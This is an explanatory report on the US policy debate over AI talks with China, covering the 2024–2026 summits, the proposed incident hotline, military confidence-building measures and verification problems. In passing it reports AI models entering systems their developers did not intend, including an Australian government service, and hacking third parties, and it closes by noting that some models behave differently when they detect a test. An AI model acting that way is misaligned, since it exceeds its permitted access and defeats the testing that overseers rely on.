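# The US think-tank debate on whether AI talks with China are worth pursuing

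## The official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American policy researchers disagree about whether the US government should hold official talks with China on the risks of artificial intelligence, and what such talks could achieve. Supporters argue that two rivals building the same dangerous technology have reason to warn each other when something goes wrong and to compare how they test their systems. Sceptics doubt that Beijing would keep its promises, and worry that Washington would make concessions on chips to secure the meetings. Some would rather work through international AI summits or the United Nations. Much of the argument comes from research institutes such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whose fellows write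 in their own names.

For about eighteen months after November 2024, whether to pursue AI talks with China was a largely hypothetical question. Then Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and at the second meeting they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a line for reporting accidents. They were prompted partly by Mythos, a powerful model that the US company Anthropic had released only to a limited extent. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published after the first summit, Lizzi C. Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting Chinese users out. Lee saw that attitude give way to a more practical fear that US firms might build very capable hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese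 telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. In the same forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wrote that the release had increased concern in Washington and Beijing about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. *Export controls* here means the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

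A *confidence-building measure* is a limited step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misjudgement between rivals without requiring them to trust each other or limit their forces. *Verification* means using independent evidence to check that the other side is keeping its promises. A *Track II dialogue* brings together experts from two countries who do not negotiate for their governments. Everything described below is official, or "Track I", and none of it includes verification.

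### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The American summary of the meeting tied the talks to the risks of advanced systems and to improving safety, while the Chinese summary referred more broadly to a government dialogue on AI. Neither summary gave a date or an agenda for the talks.

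The two governments held the Geneva talks six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team that included technical experts. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a team made up mainly of foreign-policy officials. The Americans had prepared to discuss safety and risk management, but the Chinese officials pressed them on export controls, a subject to which the technical experts could not contribute.

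Afterwards the two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and they set no date for a second round. Washington called the exchange candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing stressed its objection to American restrictions and its preference for the UN as the main venue for governing AI.

Biden and Xi reached one substantive understanding before Biden left office. Meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their published accounts of the meeting. That statement did not cover conventional weapons or the warning and intelligence systems that inform a nuclear decision, and it gave neither country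 a way to check on the other.

After Geneva, the next AI exchange that either government announced came twenty-eight months later, in September 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 put AI back on the leaders' agenda, though how firmly is unclear. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the official American list of results, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment, but does not mention AI.

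Other accounts do mention AI. Lee wrote of an "AI safety protocol discussion" around the summit and thought China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries. Triolo said only that the summit had underscored the need for a real dialogue on frontier AI, which suggests that he did not think one existed yet. The leaders or their staffs probably discussed AI but settled nothing that they chose to put in writing.

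### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators began the next round. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks. They also discussed AI, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. China's commerce ministry then described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within that mechanism, since different ministries had led the earlier talks in Geneva.

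Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security threats. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on this channel in the talks.

Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. They still agreed on a standing dialogue (the SI Dialogue) and a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident (the incident channel).

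The two governments published separate texts. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight. China's State Council released the ministry's wording on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed it alongside the American version.

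The two texts match closely. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and both commit the countries to a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ on two points:

- **The name.** Washington calls the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any agreement on terms.
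- **The date.** The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", the Chinese ministry that it would occur "in November 2026".

The first difference probably just reflects Trump's choice of words, but it means the two governments have not publicly agreed on a name for their forum. The second matters because nobody has announced the exchange.

Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The American text does not mention this. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

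The Chinese text also records a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It lists this plan separately from the AI items and does not connect it to the incident channel.

The largest omission in both texts is a definition of "incident". The American proposal had a rough threshold, national security threats, but the published wording has none. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to OpenAI, another leading US developer, entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The September texts don't establish whether Washington would have to call Beijing about such a case. The victim was a third country and the known harm was slight, but the model had entered a government system that its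 developer had not meant it to enter.

### What each side wanted from November

Both sides left the details for the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The account then suggested three directions of its own. The governments could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. They could also place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice, though this suggestion is hard to reconcile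 with Kratsios's warning.

Bessent gave the American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

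Both agendas include the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese government's published summary does not include the testing before release that Bessent emphasized. Bessent's reported remarks include nothing like the penalties for silence that Yuyuan Tantian suggested.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

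Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten export controls again, this time to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the chip dispute as fresh friction behind a very warm public display.

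The two governments' accounts of this meeting differ more than their September accounts did. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. It reports Xi as saying that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and should ensure that AI always stays under human control, but it does not present this as something the two men agreed on. It does not mention military decisions, the SI Dialogue or the incident channel. Nor does it mention export controls by name, which had preoccupied the Chinese side in Geneva but were also missing from the Chinese list of results in September.

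Bessent went much further the next day. In a television interview, he presented an agreement on military AI as one of the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version could cover a drone choosing its route or a program ranking targets, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. He did not say what counts as major, or whether "involved" means approving an action or merely watching it.

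On paper, the Shenzhen understanding would be a large advance on Lima, since it extends the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it rests on an American official's description, while both governments' accounts include the Lima sentence. Xi's call for human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but Beijing has offered little further confirmation. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

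### Whether the dialogue has met

No public source appears to show that the SI Dialogue met in November. Before the summit, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") reported that Bessent had said senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and a hotline. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the summit ended, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Officials may have held it quietly around the summit, counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or postponed it.

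Neither government has publicly named anyone to lead the dialogue. He Lifeng and Bessent are the obvious candidates, because they led the September talks and China's commerce ministry places the AI exchange inside the trade mechanism they run. If it stays there, economic officials will be running talks that security and foreign-policy officials handled in Geneva, and a tariff dispute could interrupt them. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

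The governments have likewise agreed to create the incident channel but have not said publicly who staffs it, whether it works yet, or what the receiving side should do after an alert. Their next obvious chance to provide these details is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters named tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

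## The case for talks with modest aims

The two governments have a dialogue but almost no agreed agenda for it. Most American researchers who favour talks would use them to exchange information and make arrangements for emergencies, and would either postpone treaties or not seek them at all. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie, makes the fullest case for this approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

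### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's first premise, that an AI catastrophe in one country could spill across borders, is the easiest of his premises to accept. June's Medicare intrusion began with an American company's model, and a more capable model could do far more damage in the same way. So the United States has a stake in how carefully Chinese companies build their models, although it can't regulate those companies, and China has the same stake in American models.

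Sheehan then argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, in part because of the rivalry between the two countries. Even the leading AI scientists also do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful, so a treaty would have few established practices to require. He considers it much more important that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they adopt the same measures.

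Domestic decisions matter most, because each government will test or restrain its own companies' models when it thinks its security depends on doing so, whatever the other does. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander take this view in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), and offer the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They say each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But Lima was an easy case, since it required neither government to give up anything it wanted.

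Sheehan argues that the two countries need to talk even if each will follow its own interests, because each has information the other lacks. Experts could warn each other about new threats and compare ways of detecting and controlling dangerous capabilities, which would make models in both countries safer. Officials would also learn what the other country is doing. Sheehan expects that without this knowledge, leaders on each side will assume the other has abandoned safety to race ahead. This second benefit depends on what officials learn, since the talks would confirm American fears if they revealed that Chinese labs barely test their strongest models.

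Sheehan expects Americans to learn something too. Frontier safety research is better established in the United States, but China has spent four years building a system that requires models to be registered and tested, AI-generated content to be labeled, and companion chatbots to follow strict rules. He thinks Washington could borrow some of the regulatory mechanisms, but he does not want it to copy the system, parts of which conflict with American values on free speech.

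None of this requires Americans to believe Chinese promises. Sheehan separates trust in the other side's intentions, which he considers unrealistic and unnecessary, from confidence in its understanding of the technology and its risks. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes the danger of AI-designed pathogens "very seriously" and tests for it, the Americans can't take the official's word for it, but they can ask what the tests measure and what happens to a model that fails. The answers will often show whether anyone has worked on the problem. Sheehan treats them as evidence to combine with an analysis of China's interests when predicting what it might do. They are better evidence of neglect than of good conduct, because ignorance is hard to hide from a specialist, while a government can send well-informed scientists to a meeting and overrule them at home.

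### When to share a safety technique with a rival

Some knowledge that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. His example is a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

He does not define either percentage, but a simple reading shows why the trade looks attractive. If "25 percent safer" means that the chance of a catastrophic accident falls by a quarter, and "2 percent more capable" means that an accident would do 2 percent more damage, then expected damage (the chance multiplied by the harm) falls to 0.75 × 1.02, or about 77 percent of its former level. On this reading, the technique would stop being worth sharing only if the 2 percent gain in capability made accidents a third more damaging.

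The calculation assumes that safety and capability can be measured separately, although no agreed scale exists for either. It also assumes that Chinese developers would adopt the whole technique, including any part that slows them down. Most importantly, it assumes that the harm is one Beijing also wants to avoid, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better tool for the Chinese military, and in that case the "safer" part of the technique works against US interests. Ten such techniques, if their effects compounded, would also make Chinese models about 22 percent more capable.

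Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, he suggests officials discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

### Sharing tests for extreme risks

Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Sheehan, would also begin with testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written just before the Beijing summit, he compared the tests AI needs with crash tests for cars. He noted that the comparison is loose because developers update models after release and users discover new capabilities in them. Both countries' testing methods are new and mostly unstandardized.

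Singer suggests that American and Chinese specialists compare how they organize *red teams*, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. They could do this without revealing what the teams found. He would forbid either side to share the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model, or the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields like biology, where the same facts can be used for medicine or weapons. He also wants the US government to prepare with the companies that build frontier models, since they know best which details would give away trade secrets, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

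He thinks this conversation can succeed now because Chinese researchers have begun to do similar work. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its results similar to his company's. That is good evidence that some Chinese scientists understand the problem, but weaker evidence that the officials who would run the talks do.

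MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to a few topics: cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would add the security of open-source models, which users can download and modify beyond the developer's control. Almost all of China's models are open source, so this gap in Chinese safety matters to Americans. But they warn Washington against using the talks to press China to abandon open release, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. To avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva, they want delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts from government agencies.

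### Misuse by non-state actors, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Terrorists and criminals are a natural subject for such talks because neither government gains from arming them. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue, Kyle Chan proposed three forms of cooperation.

Chan first proposes that the two countries agree on common limits for what models may produce on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. This would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker refused by one country's models turns to the other's. Open models weaken this idea considerably, because an attacker can download one and strip out the limits. His second measure is to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including sample prompts and patterns of behaviour, so that each country could recognize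 the same methods at home. The two countries have cooperated in a limited way before on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. His third measure is an emergency line for cases such as a criminal group disguising its attack as the other government's.

Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in the same collection, endorsed the measures but doubted they would be enough. Laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint of nuclear facilities, which makes verification much harder. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, favoured small, separate steps such as parallel safety practices, an approach close to Sheehan's. Qi added that controls on misuse should not hold back legitimate development or widen the technology gap between countries, a condition Sheehan does not emphasize.

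The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to the Tsinghua centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The work on terms matters because two governments can sign the same sentence about human control and mean different things by it.

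In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, said it is meant to explore ideas that officials have no time to develop, and that governments can use or disown the results. He said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said on the podcast that progress had been uneven and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. He called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Both men have a stake in the dialogue's reputation, and its influence on official policy is hard to trace. The dialogue may be most useful as a source of measures that Chinese and American experts have already debated.

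### The incident channel

The incident channel is the proposed measure closest to being set up, and researchers have published more detail about it than the governments have. After the Beijing summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a provisional design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They think the existing lines are unsuitable because the military one requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people who staff such lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI failure means.

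Under their design, a government would call about a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. For instance, thieves might steal a frontier model and spread it worldwide, or a hijacked system might attack infrastructure in several countries at once. Gradual deterioration in a model would not qualify, nor would an attack clearly attributable to a state, which the two governments would handle elsewhere. The Medicare intrusion probably falls below this threshold. The threshold is reasonable for an emergency line, but near misses would then have to come up in the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh also recommend, partly to keep the line working.

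A caller on the proposed hotline would give technical facts and not assign blame. In the United States, the State Department would answer calls with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. In China, the foreign ministry would answer with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh chose civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to break down when relations worsen. Calls would be voluntary, so neither government would break a commitment by staying silent.

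The government whose AI system has failed is the obvious one to make the call, but another government might learn of the failure first. An earlier Lawfare article described a scenario in which China learns that an AI system built in a third country has begun to accumulate money on stock markets and is trying to reach critical infrastructure. Beijing might then want to call Washington, even though the system belongs to neither country.

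Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline. In Jiang's example, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country's system treats the response as an attack. A caller could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The call couldn't stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it might stop the retaliation that follows. Military officers would also know more than diplomats about a drone or cyber weapon that had gone wrong.

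A standing forum and a crisis hotline are compatible. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea. The forum would have separate groups for military and non-military matters, and it would adapt existing defence communication lines for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Lucy Luo, writing for Carnegie, likewise argued that an AI hotline should correct the shortcomings of earlier crisis lines. For sceptics, the main shortcoming is that Chinese officials have sometimes not answered.

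### Military confidence-building measures

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, while other measures would make dangerous incidents rarer or easier to interpret. Erica Lonergan, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), suggests judging the September agreement as a set of such confidence-building measures, since it doesn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them.

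Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, gave one of the most concrete lists of further steps in a Brookings–Tsinghua exchange led by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Several of his measures would work without any inspection:

- Each military would notify the other before peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces such as drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. A swarm that appeared without warning would be easier to mistake for an attack.
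- The two would exchange the principles and procedures they use to test military AI, but not the code.
- In routine encounters, such as one country's aircraft intercepting another's, a human would have to authorize any use of weapons.
- Officials would agree on ways to authenticate messages, and promise not to fake each other's communications with AI. A convincing imitation of a general's voice could otherwise turn a crisis line into a hazard.
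- Both countries would pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

Kahl prefers steps like these because anything stronger would be very difficult to verify. The same software can serve civilian and military purposes, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections close enough to find out might expose weaknesses or invite espionage. But several of these pledges would also be almost impossible to check. Notice of an exercise can be checked, because the other side can watch whether the exercise takes place as described.

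Sisson and Jiang returned to nuclear systems in September 2026. AsiaOne reported that Sisson wanted only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed similar red lines and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, doesn't include such a definition.

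American think tanks supported the nuclear measure before the two governments agreed to it. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published the month before the Geneva talks, suggested that agreement on human control of nuclear weapons could begin a wider norm. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle seven months later. Paul Scharre of CNAS and Michael Depp, who had also argued for it, wrote in War on the Rocks that China's agreement was a valuable first step and that much work remained. The blueprint also recommended that the working group meet regularly and share civilian testing standards, and gave the rarity of military AI systems as one reason. That reason is less convincing now that China's state security minister describes AI as playing a key role on the battlefield.

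Some Chinese participants are more cautious than Kahl about going further on military issues. In the Tsinghua centre's June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao recommends building on existing principles before attempting substantive military talks, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. Sun would extend the Lima principle to other nuclear powers and perhaps to other strategic weapons, but considers a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If officials in Beijing share this view, the civilian part of the modest agenda will advance first.

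### Talking about the pace of development

All of these proposals leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they can. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the September talks to address the pace of development. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they argued that researchers need time to learn how to control advanced models, and that commercial and geopolitical competition is taking that time away. They cited incidents where OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked third parties, and a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development.

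They wanted American officials to brief the Chinese on one of the OpenAI incidents and then ask whether Beijing would consider ways to slow development if a "genuine security threat" arose. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which had urged the two countries to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. The report did not call for an immediate pause. It set out five results to aim for: an emergency line, a narrow definition of such a threat, a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting, a declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by Trump and Xi. Only the emergency line appears in the two September texts, neither of which mentions pacing.

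The report agrees with Sheehan that talks can rest on self-interest. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party would see an uncontrollable American model as a threat to its own rule, and so has reason to ask how Washington plans to prevent one. It also argues that the United States might gain from publishing its control research even if China kept its own research secret, because Chinese developers could then build safer models. Sheehan's 25 percent example follows the same logic.

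They disagree on whether one country's restraint must depend on the other's. A government can benefit from testing its own models more carefully even if its rival does nothing. But if it alone slows its companies down, it may lose its lead and still face a dangerous model built abroad. Bessent made this objection on 8 September, saying that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The Center for American Progress authors replied that Chinese cooperation might change that, and that Washington should at least ask. But a promise to slow down would be worth little without some way to detect secret training, so their proposal would eventually require the kind of verified agreement that Sheehan considers out of reach for now.

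Sheehan restated his position that month in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), written with Julian Gewirtz. They write that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but have plenty to discuss. That is probably true of both governments. Whether talks without a slowdown are enough depends on how quickly safety research advances compared with the models. If the research falls behind, both governments will learn from better tests that they have a problem, but they will have no way to gain time to solve it. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. The argument for discussing the pace of AI development now is that they could take a long time to agree even on a definition of the danger.

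## The case against talks, and the replies

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing would make serious commitments on AI safety or keep them. Yet in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he accepts a dialogue confined to safety. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, also favours talking, provided the United States signs nothing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is more hostile, and told Semafor after the Beijing summit that he didn't "see the path right now" and doubted that China was a trustworthy partner. The argument doesn't follow party lines, since Republican senator James Lankford supported the talks. Most of the argument is about what Beijing would gain from meetings and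 whether Washington could rely on anything that came of them.

### Standing as a responsible power

Talks may reward Beijing simply by taking place. Craig Singleton directs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security institute in Washington. On an FDD press call a week before the Beijing summit, he said that Xi wanted the meeting to validate China's status as a superpower (*Previewing the Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). He also thought Xi wanted time to make China less vulnerable to American pressure. He added that past technology dialogues had "produced more process than progress", though his remarks about Xi's aims concerned the summit as a whole.

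Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, believes China's stated worries about AI safety are performative, meant "to make the Americans look bad", according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

Chinese companies have provided some evidence that Chinese officials are insincere about AI safety. The documents that DeepSeek released with its V4 model in April did not mention safeguards common in American labs, according to The Economist. US government researchers found that an earlier DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. But carelessness by companies doesn't prove that officials are insincere. The labs may lack the time and money for testing, or may think their models are too weak to be very dangerous. If Chinese models really are less safe,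 Americans also have more reason to discuss testing with Chinese regulators.

Beijing did look like the more careful government in September, when Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. But Beijing would have had that advantage without any talks, because it came from Trump's position on regulation. Washington can also send specialists to quiet working meetings, which give Xi much less prestige than a state visit does.

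### Chips for safety

McGuire argues that Beijing uses AI dialogues to seek technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls in Geneva. People familiar with those talks went further, telling The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the controls. McGuire has inside knowledge of this history, but he also worked on the chip controls and has a stake in defending them.

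He fears a bargain of *chips for safety*, in which the US would ease limits on chip sales in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. The leading advocates of modest talks reject it too. Singer wrote that Washington should turn down any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that the bargain would fail even as safety policy, because making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government won't make as a half-hearted concession to someone else. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, he writes, "we should walk away". MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude both export controls and access to American models from the talks.

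Some Americans would consider the trade. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, also at CFR, argued in a New York Times article that the controls had failed and that the two countries needed an agreement on AI safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" and saying that Washington should be open to compromise on them. Fedasiuk takes the opposite view in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026), arguing for exporting advanced computing power, "just not to China".

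Events in 2026 give little support to the idea that safety talks will lead Washington to give up its chip controls. The Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January, months before the two governments agreed to talk about AI. In May, Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). MLex attributed this partly to China's progress toward making its own chips. In November, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though Washington had just tightened the controls.

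The danger is probably greater in trade negotiations, because Bessent and He Lifeng may end up leading both those and the SI Dialogue. Keeping chips off the dialogue's agenda offers less protection if the same two people can discuss them in the trade negotiations.

### Maximum pressure and Chinese distrust

McGuire would pair a narrow dialogue with what he calls "maximum pressure". He puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and estimates that much tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24 months. He writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so it still depends on chips that it buys, smuggles or rents abroad. He argues that once Beijing saw the gap widening and feared what American models could do, it would want limits on them and accept limits on its own. It would also comply, because it would expect Washington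 to catch it cheating and retaliate.

Bessent shares part of this reasoning, telling CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is. In a policy memo described by Domino Theory, Anthropic makes the related argument that in a close race, companies in both countries would rush out products and spend less time checking that they were safe.

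Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at Carnegie, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. In the nineteenth century, stronger foreign powers forced China into what Chinese people still call the "unequal treaties", and that history makes officials wary of any deal that might slow their country's development or fix it in second place. On this account, a wider American lead would make Beijing more afraid of American AI and less willing to sign any agreement about its own.

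McGuire's evidence partly supports Zhao. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for helping to weaken the Soviet Union. One Cold War example favours McGuire, since Moscow agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, when it was well behind in nuclear weapons. But he credits those agreements to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he says Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. The example therefore shows that a weaker power may sign agreements after a crisis, but it doesn't show that pressure alone would persuade it to.

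Paul Triolo objects that talking publicly about denying China technology will make technical discussions of safety harder. The leaders still met under pressure at the Shenzhen summit, but that doesn't show that their specialists would speak freely. Zhao's account is a reason to prefer modest talks to a treaty, because Beijing can compare testing methods without accepting a lower rank.

### What an inspector could check

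McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, says any agreement with China on AI safety would be "impossible to verify". Agreements on missiles are easier to verify. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the warheads on it, and satellites could watch the silos between visits. Missiles also take a long time to build and can't be copied overnight, and their type and number of warheads give a fair idea of the damage they could do.

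An inspector could count the chips in a known data centre and measure its electricity use. That would show whether the chips were busy, but not whether they were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. If the developer cooperated, the inspector could also record a digital fingerprint of the file, to check later whether it had changed, but the developer could keep a second copy elsewhere and train it further the next day. Nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its weights. The inspector could test the model if the developer allowed it, but a test reveals only what the testers manage to draw out, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

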